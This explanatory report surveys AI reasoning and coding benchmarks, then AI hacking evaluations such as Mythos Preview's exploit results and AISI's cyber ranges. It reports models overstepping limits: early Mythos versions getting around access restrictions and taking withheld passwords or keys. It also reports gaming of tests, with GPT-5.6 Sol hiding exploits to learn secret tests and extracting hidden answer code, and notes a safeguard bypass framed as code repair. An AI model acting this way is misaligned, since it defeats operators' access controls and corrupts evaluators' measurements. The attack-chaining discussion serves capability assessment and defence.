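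The team also collected 128 answers to each puzzle from GPT-4o. At least one was right for 69% of the puzzles, compared with 32% on a single try. But picking the most common answer raised the score only to about 38%. GPT-4o often produced a right answer that this method failed to pick out, so anyone with an independent way to check answers could get many more correct solutions from the same model.

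### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar experiments. They used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

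On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less, although they were well below their token limit. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, and they failed at the same point even when the researchers supplied the algorithm and the model only had to follow it.

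Shojaee and colleagues also found a hint that models were relying on recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about 100 moves right in a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after four moves of a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. They suggested that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples in training.

Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. His best point is that the river-crossing puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team included such puzzles and marked every model wrong on them. This doesn't explain the failure on the 11-move version, which has a solution.

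Lawsen also argued that models stop early on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because the full list of moves is too long. At about 10 tokens per move, however, 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models cut their answers short anyway. When he asked instead for a short program that solves 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly. But he ran few trials, and the task is a poor way to tell reasoning from recall, because the program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

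Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep answers short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed at around 8 disks, so long answers were not the whole problem. On solvable river crossings, however, it reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is evidently a bad measure of how much reasoning a puzzle takes.

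### What a sudden collapse can and can't show

The Apple team took the collapse as evidence that the models lack general reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) make this argument explicit in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% past some level of difficulty. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall points to pattern matching.

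Their own arithmetic undermines this. They use the same formula for independent steps as before, which gives a p^(2^n − 1) chance of solving n disks. If p is 0.999, the model solves 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Its score collapses within four disks even though its procedure and its reliability at each step stay the same.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more realistic version. They assume that small errors in a model's attention add up over a long task, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In the simplest case, with two independent directions in which the error can grow, their formula for accuracy becomes

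a = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a small noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The general formula fitted most of their data, from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, although it failed completely in one case. So a steep fall in accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model reasons or recalls, because plain carelessness produces one too.

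How a model fails can be more informative than the fact that it failed. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. It moved correctly up to move 22, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made illegal moves for another 40 steps and declared the puzzle solved at move 63. The model had the right general procedure but lost track of the disks.

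A harness can keep a model from losing track. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves. It gave each move to a separate agent call, took votes until one answer was far enough ahead, and threw out suspicious responses. The result is impressive evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of logic, because the designers had divided up the problem themselves.

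Newer models can solve harder problems than earlier ones could, but they still fail when the problems get hard enough. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved every trivial, easy and normal version of the grid puzzle Tents, but none of the five hard ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on the block-stacking problems in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), apparently by using its written reasoning as a working memory and clearing one tower at a time. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) adds grid puzzles larger than any in the original ZebraLogic set.

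Human-written puzzles are less uniform, and the best models still miss many of them. On a sample of 255 puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol got 74.8% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 66.1%. Some of these puzzles may well be in the training data, but if so, recall didn't help the models enough to solve the whole sample.

### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

The strongest evidence against recall comes from new mathematical proofs, which no training set could have contained because they didn't yet exist. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues cite a version that also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress in September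 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The models had learned a vast number of known techniques, and mathematicians were involved, but both are true of any human proof. Combining known techniques in a way that thousands of experts had missed is reasoning by any useful definition. If the models were only repeating their training data, this combination would have to appear somewhere in it.

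These proofs are weak evidence of how well an average attempt goes. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so a system can fail any number of times and needs to succeed only once. An attacker who can easily check results can similarly keep trying until something works, whereas someone who acts on a model's first answer needs that answer to be right.

### Right once, or right every time

Kelly and colleagues set out to measure that difference with 544 simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three small variations. Every model answered each question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is

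C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. This gives 100% for six right answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
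| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure of getting all 16 right. A model with a 97% success rate and independent errors would get only about 61% on that measure. These models did better because their errors cluster. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

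Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers, and weak logic causes few of them. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, GPT-6.2 Astra met the strict standard 98.3% of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon each did so 97.5% of the time. These scores depend on inference compute, however. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score hardly changed.

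Models also do worse on the test than they would in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models got wrong. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, but each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure comparable to the 86%.

### From a single function to a paid project

Coding tests have the same problems as logic tests, but a computer can check the answers by running them. Early tests such as OpenAI's HumanEval, from 2021, required a model to write one short function at a time, such as one that sorts a list in an unusual way, and then ran it on a set of examples. Such functions resemble many others on the web, so a model can write many of them largely from recall.

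SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, is much closer to a programmer's job. It uses faults that users reported in open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the entire code base, and must find the cause and edit the code. The repair counts if it passes the tests that came with the original human fix and doesn't break anything that worked before.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked coding tasks, rose very quickly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), which relies mostly on developers' own scores, reports that frontier models from before 2025 solved between 17% and 49% of the tasks. By March 2026 the highest score was about 81%, and the top five models were within 1.3 points of each other. That gap is six or seven tasks, less than the statistical uncertainty in a single score, so the test can no longer distinguish the best models.

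The benchmark is also badly exposed to contamination, because the projects, bug reports, discussions and accepted fixes are all public. A model may have already seen the exact fix a task asks for, or a later version of the same file with the bug removed. A failed task doesn't always mean the model is weak, since tests written for one particular fix can reject another that works just as well.

SWE-bench's successors use the remedies already described. SWE-bench-Live keeps adding recent bug reports. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, requires longer repairs across several files and takes some of its tasks from private commercial code. Private code protects better against recall, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks and have to trust whoever runs the test.

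Paid work is harder to memorise, because clients rarely want exactly what someone has already published. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

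A sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is hard to attribute to leaked answers. Many of the projects involve design, video or architecture, though, so the increase doesn't reflect coding alone. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly 6 projects in 10.

### What nuanced coding adds

A programmer can write every function correctly and still end up with a program that doesn't work. Suppose one function in a London firm's booking system stores appointments in local time. Another function, in a file that someone else wrote years earlier, treats them as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and converts them to local time for display. The program works in winter, when the two times are the same, but after the clocks go forward, every appointment appears an hour late.

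Each function passes its own tests, particularly if they were written in January, before the clocks changed for summer. To find the fault, a programmer has to follow an appointment from one file to the other and notice that the number means something different in each. The repair also takes care, because if the invoicing code already subtracts an hour in summer to compensate, correcting only the display function leaves two parts of the program using different rules.

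Time-zone mistakes are among the most common in programming, and any frontier model's training data describes thousands of them, so recall may be enough to suggest one from the complaint alone. But the training data doesn't show which two functions in this firm's program are inconsistent with each other. The model has to work that out from the code, and an agent can then confirm it by running the program with a date in July.

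Tests of single functions can't measure the ability to find false assumptions in a large program. Tests that involve fixing bugs in whole code bases measure it only in part, because the bug report often points towards the faulty behaviour and sometimes names the file. In the hardest version, the model gets no bug report, only a large program that appears to work, and must find which of the program's assumptions are false.

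## Why would general skill turn into hacking skill?

Vulnerability researchers, the specialists who look for security flaws, make their living by finding the false assumptions in large programs. The argument that better general models will be better hackers rests on that overlap with ordinary coding. It has four premises:

1. Attacking software consists mostly of reading code, forming hypotheses about where it might fail, testing them and combining the results.
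2. Models get better at all of this as their general coding, reasoning and planning improve.
3. A computer can often check whether an attack worked, so a model can keep trying.
4. The skills that repair software also serve to attack it.

If all four are true, a company that trains a better programmer also gets a better hacker, whether or not it wants one.

### What an attack requires

Irregular describes effective hacking as a loop of observation, hypothesis and testing. Anthropic's researchers saw Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos announced in April 2026, work this way. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run, in which the model read the code, guessed what might be wrong with it and ran the program to check, repeating these steps as necessary. It then reported a flaw with evidence or concluded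 that there was none. An agent repairing an invoicing program follows the same steps with a different goal.

The table shows roughly how general skills correspond to the stages of an intrusion.

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | General skill |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the target | Work out which systems exist and how they connect | Reading and summarising |
| Finding a weakness | Notice where the software's assumptions can fail | Logic, reading code |
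| Turning it into access | Write and debug a program that uses the weakness | Coding |
| Reaching the goal | Combine partial results and choose the next step | Planning |
| Recovering from failure | Work out why an attempt failed and try another route | All of these |

Hacking most resembles repairing code when an attacker studies a copy of a program on their own computer. Breaking into a live network can also involve using stolen passwords, deceiving employees and staying unnoticed, and repairing code gives a model little practice at these. Irregular found that the models of late 2025 were good at individual steps, such as choosing a command or interpreting a log, but bad at keeping track of the whole network and changing course when blocked.

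Skill at ordinary coding has also carried over unevenly. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles software development. Yet in the scores they collected, the best agents repaired 78.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified but scored only 28.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known security flaws in large projects. CyberGym scores soon caught up. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview.

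### Easy checks and many attempts

The easiest flaws to check are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it. A standard tool stops the program when this happens, so it is clear whether a model has triggered an error. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of such flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

When results can be checked reliably, a low success rate is mostly a problem of cost. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen less serious problems. The run that found the main flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

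Zhuo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to criminals, who need to make a profit and not to succeed every time. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability q and brings in V when it does, it pays on average whenever

q × V > c

An attempt that costs $2 and works once in a thousand times is worth making if a success brings in more than $2,000.

Some flaws have no such check. If a login page lets in the wrong person, nothing crashes and the program does what its code tells it to, so someone has to decide what the program was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check with logic flaws like this one, although Mythos Preview found many. Attackers on live systems also often can't tell why an attempt failed.

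### Repairing and attacking

Suppose the London firm's booking system checks that a customer owns an appointment before displaying it, but not before cancelling it. Nearly all the difficulty is in noticing the flaw, and that task is the same for a programmer who wants to add the missing check and an attacker who wants to cancel other people's appointments.

This overlap caused a practical problem in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the directive was prompted by a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which was essentially to ask a model to read some code and fix its flaws.

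Repair and attack differ more for memory flaws. The repair may be a single line that checks a length, while the attacker has to get past several layers of protection to do anything useful. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In the company's test, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

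So for a while, general training had produced models that were good at repairing flaws but could barely exploit them. The idea that the same skills serve repair and attack is much stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, though a single new model closed most of that gap. The Firefox test was also easier than a real attack. It left out the browser's sandbox, which confines damage to one part of the program, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws.

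### Why several minor flaws can matter more than one severe flaw

Modern operating systems have layers of protection, so a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action. One flaw might let an attacker read a little memory that should be private. Another might let them change some memory without knowing what they are changing, because the system shuffles its contents. Each flaw is of limited use alone, but an attacker who combines them can find where to make a change and then make it, which may be enough to take over the machine.

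Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to gain full control of a Linux computer where it already had an ordinary user's access. But even after several thousand scans, the system's layers of defense had helped keep the model from remotely exploiting any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel, the core of the system.

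Chains are a problem for defenders partly because security teams usually rate flaws one at a time and fix the severe ones first. A program with 40 known minor flaws has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Nearly all of these are useless, and a person won't check thousands to find one that works, but an agent can check a great many. Two companies with early access to Mythos Preview, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that it combined low-severity flaws into severe exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). They used the results to decide which minor flaws to fix first, which helps defenders because repairing any one link usually breaks the chain.

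### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

The best-known evidence for the whole argument is a short passage by Carlini and colleagues about Mythos Preview's hacking skills. They write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which instead "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The skills are "emergent" in the narrower sense that developers did not deliberately train them.

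*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, restated the claim more strongly, saying that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". That could mean that no post-training task involved security, which Anthropic did not say. Training a model to repair code, for instance, may well include repairing security flaws, even if nobody intended to teach it hacking.

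It is even less likely that Mythos Preview's training data contained no security material. The system card describes the data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The public internet contains decades of vulnerability reports, security textbooks and explanations of past attacks. The model almost certainly learned from much of this material, in much the same way as it learned grammar.

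The phrase "not explicitly trained" therefore describes Anthropic's intentions more than what the model learned from. To show that general skill alone is enough, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without any security material, and compare them, which would be extremely expensive at this scale. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removing the material wouldn't help much, because a model that can reason about systems can work out new attacks by itself, but this is an argument, not an experimental result.

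The indirect evidence is better. Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody knew about, so it did more than recall them. It may also have gone beyond known methods. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the researchers who made the test, had privately discussed the plan it used with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. He knew of no public information about the technique.

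General and hacking ability also jumped together. Anthropic's own index of general capability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the company split the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into a separate index and put the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If hacking skill is a by-product of general skill, the two should jump together. But Anthropic attributes the general jump to research advances that it keeps secret, so outsiders can't check whether those advances particularly favoured security.

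The system card's chapter on misbehaviour reports that when early versions of the model met an obstacle during ordinary tasks, they sometimes got around access restrictions, and in several cases obtained passwords or keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete its assigned task. A skilled and persistent programming model may get around a restriction as it would any other obstacle, and so start hacking without being asked.

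OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, so a peculiarity of Anthropic's training is a less likely explanation. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI cautiously concluded that if hacking skill is a by-product of general gains, more could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* dropped the "if" and reported the by-product explanation as AISI's finding. But the two companies could also have reached the same level because both trained their models on security tasks.

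### Other explanations for the jump

Deliberate security training would be a natural step for developers. A computer can check many exploits automatically, so they suit the same kind of reinforcement learning as code. Irregular credits the gains of 2025 to better reasoning, better-curated training data and better harnesses, without estimating how much each contributed. If Anthropic did no targeted training, a developer that wanted a hacking model could probably build a more capable one than Mythos Preview.

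More inference compute is another possible explanation, since AISI's results for Mythos were still improving at the largest amount AISI tested. Spending on the search for flaws also rose at the same time, as Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations reported 142% more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Older models might have found many of these flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

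The case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests the same. After other AI tools had examined its code, Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. Spending can't easily explain the Firefox result, because Opus 4.6 also had hundreds of attempts.

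### How much does the harness do?

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) argues in its update on harnesses that a well-built harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models in a good harness can match the best models. It concludes that organisations don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves, and warns that attackers benefit in the same way. Several such harnesses are free to download, including one from Anthropic.

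ASD names only one test in support, CyberGym. Epoch AI suspects that the best models are near the highest possible score on it, partly because some of its tasks are badly specified. If so, CyberGym can't show how far mid-tier models lag behind on harder work.

Riegler and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution from that of the hand-built parts around it. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities. The full system found all nine. The researchers then removed the parts experts had built by hand: a search for suspicious patterns in the code, a set of test inputs designed to cause crashes, and a step that corrected the labels on the results. On its own, the model caused none of the nine crashes, pointed to two of the nine faulty lines, and correctly named the type of flaw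 for one.

The system found none of the nine flaws without the expert-built parts and all nine with them, but those parts found nearly all of the flaws themselves, so the result doesn't show that the right equipment turns a weak model into a strong hacker. Pattern matching and the prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system also found the only flaw credited to the model. The researchers had also refined the system over five versions against these same nine flaws, and they acknowledge that a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software.

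The experiment is a good reason not to credit a model with everything its harness achieves, but it can't show how much a harness adds to a frontier model, because the researchers didn't vary the model's size. Anthropic's set-up for Mythos Preview was far simpler. Anthropic gave the model an isolated computer, a paragraph of instructions and one file to focus on, and had another copy of the model review the report. But the set-up also included an expert-built tool for detecting memory errors, whose checks made so many attempts worthwhile.

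Better evidence that harnesses matter for strong models comes from AgentFlow, a system that searches for good harnesses automatically. Riegler and colleagues report that the same model scored between 20% and 80% on 89 general computing tasks, depending on the harness. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major web browser, two of them critical. The search took a week on 192 specialised processors.

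### Did small models find the same flaws?

Soon after the Mythos announcement, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small models could find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. He gave eight models the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight spotted it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The result spread widely among sceptics. Several people quoted it, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

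Fort's test skipped a large part of the work, which is choosing the right function to examine in a kernel of about 35,000 files. Fort had already told the models where to look in FreeBSD. A model that calls everything vulnerable would also pass this test. After a reader pointed this out, Fort showed six of the models the repaired function three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, they wrongly reported that the function was still vulnerable.

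False alarms matter a great deal when a scanner checks many files. Suppose 35 of the 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a scanner catches all 35 but also flags 5% of the others. It would produce about 1,750 false alarms, or 50 for every real flaw.

Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the whole file instead of one function and running each model eight times. None reliably found either the FreeBSD flaw or the OpenBSD one. They did much better when given only the right function, and the three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. Eight runs can show that a model is unreliable, but not that it would fail in a long search. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of runs has about a 92% chance of missing it in all eight, and Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times.

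Fort replied in *System Over Model* with a simple scanner. It sends every file to a cheap model, which summarises the file, searches it for flaws and then reviews the findings sceptically over several rounds. Each of the six models he tried found the FreeBSD flaw in at least one of three runs when given the whole file. One open-weight model found it every time and never falsely reported it in the repaired version. He then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel with a very small OpenAI model. Model fees for the whole project were under $100.

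The scan left hundreds of candidates, and Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with help from other coding assistants. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a 26-year-old memory error that the project's security team was still investigating. Fort concedes that the scanner would probably miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's full system has found. The scanner's prompts also contain advice about common types of memory error, so some of the expertise came from people.

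People arguing over these results overstate the conflict between them. Cheap models can find some serious flaws if someone builds a system that directs them and filters out their mistakes. Even the leading models of early 2026 usually failed when given only a plain request and a few attempts.

Small models have shown much less skill at building exploits. Fort asked his models how they would overcome a space limit that Mythos Preview had faced in exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. None found Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested alternatives, but he didn't run them. The fairest comparison of models comes from ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, which Cheng and colleagues describe. Models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview gained full control of that program in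 21 cases. No other model did so in the same harness, and the only one that did in a different, private harness succeeded twice.

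## What have controlled tests of AI attackers found?

Building an exploit, which ExploitBench tests, is only one part of an intrusion. Testers have tried to measure the other parts using puzzles, tasks timed against human experts, and simulated networks. The simulated networks come closest to a real attack, but they are expensive to build and slow to run. As a result, the most realistic tests have covered very few models, often with only ten or twelve attempts each.

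### Security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate flaw in a program or server. A model that outputs the right string has almost certainly exploited the flaw, so a computer can mark the answer. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models' score on such tasks had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The later model is specialised for long coding jobs, so the rise fits the argument that coding skill carries over to hacking, although two scores aren't enough to separate this effect from that of deliberate security training.

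AISI sorts its own puzzles into four levels by how much experience a person would need to solve them. In late 2023, the best models solved under 9% of apprentice puzzles, which call for less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models solved half. Expert puzzles typically call for more than ten years' experience, and no model could solve one before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

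Puzzles don't separate the best models well. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the apprentice tasks, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well. On AISI's hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in an AISI report of 30 April, according to Digital Today. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the gap between the two figures for Mythos Preview, which were published within weeks of each other. In the same report, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a reverse-engineering task (working out what a program does without its source code) that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

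The harness affects these scores too. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one leading model, and the model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best harness also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers had not yet found a good way to run the model.

Even the expert puzzles leave out most of what makes an intrusion hard. The model knows that a flaw exists, has a fairly small system to search, can tell when it has finished, and can fail repeatedly without being detected. High scores are good evidence that a model has many of the skills an attacker needs, but not that it can use them together.

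### How long a hacking task can a model finish?

Several researchers have applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports measurements from June 2025 that combined five existing sets of tasks. The best models had a horizon of six minutes, which had been doubling about every five months. AISI's figure for the middle of the same year was over an hour. The two figures differ about tenfold, but the tasks were different and Peters's models had only one try at each, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the horizons.

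*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives one growth rate for all models since 2019 and a faster one for models released since 2024. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which it called an upper bound. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it had lowered this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
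|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| The same, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

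Part of the difficulty is that AISI stops each run at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. The cap matters most on long tasks. Suppose an agent uses 200,000 tokens to do an hour of expert work. It would reach the cap after 12.5 hours' worth of work and fail every longer task, however skilled it is. A new model that needed half as many tokens would double that limit, even if the old model could have solved all the same problems with a higher cap.

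The effect can be large. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance at tasks it failed through bad luck without retesting the ones it passed.

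Removing the cap causes the opposite problem, because a curve can locate the 50% point only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Help Net Security reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly 100% of the longest tasks in AISI's set even with the cap, which left little to fit. Without the cap, success rates are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate", according to an AISI post quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI therefore lost its best measure of how fast models are improving at about the time that improvement sped up.

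Cheating makes horizons even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Although these attempts are failures on a programming test, they also show the model hacking on a small scale without being asked to.

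### A simulated network with 32 steps

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model can attack safely. In December 2025, AISI reported on a range with nine flags. Of the first three flags, models were getting better at the easiest but rarely captured the other two. AISI concluded that frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks.

AISI then published a larger study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The Last Ones imitates a company network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment, and has seven steps.

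With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22, or 69% of the steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours to finish, so by time the run was only 43% complete. The remaining steps would take an expert longer on average, so the step count overstates how close the model came to finishing.

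The models also got further when they had more tokens to spend. Progress rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for each model, and b is the number of extra steps the model completes with ten times as many tokens. In AISI's later figures, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, so its b was about 6. AISI found no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens and pointed out that an attacker needs no technical skill to use more.

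An attacker does need money, however, because every six extra steps cost ten times as much as the previous six. If this trend continued, Opus 4.6 would average 22 steps with a billion tokens and would need roughly 40 billion to average all 32. Nobody has tested budgets that large, and some runs would complete all 32 steps with far fewer tokens. When a model was that far from completing every step, waiting for a better one was likely to be cheaper than buying more tokens.

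On the industrial range, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. Earlier models could not reliably complete even one step.

### The first model to finish

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with the same limit of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, about what the trend for Opus 4.6 would predict with ten times as many tokens. Since three runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6, which had not finished the test.

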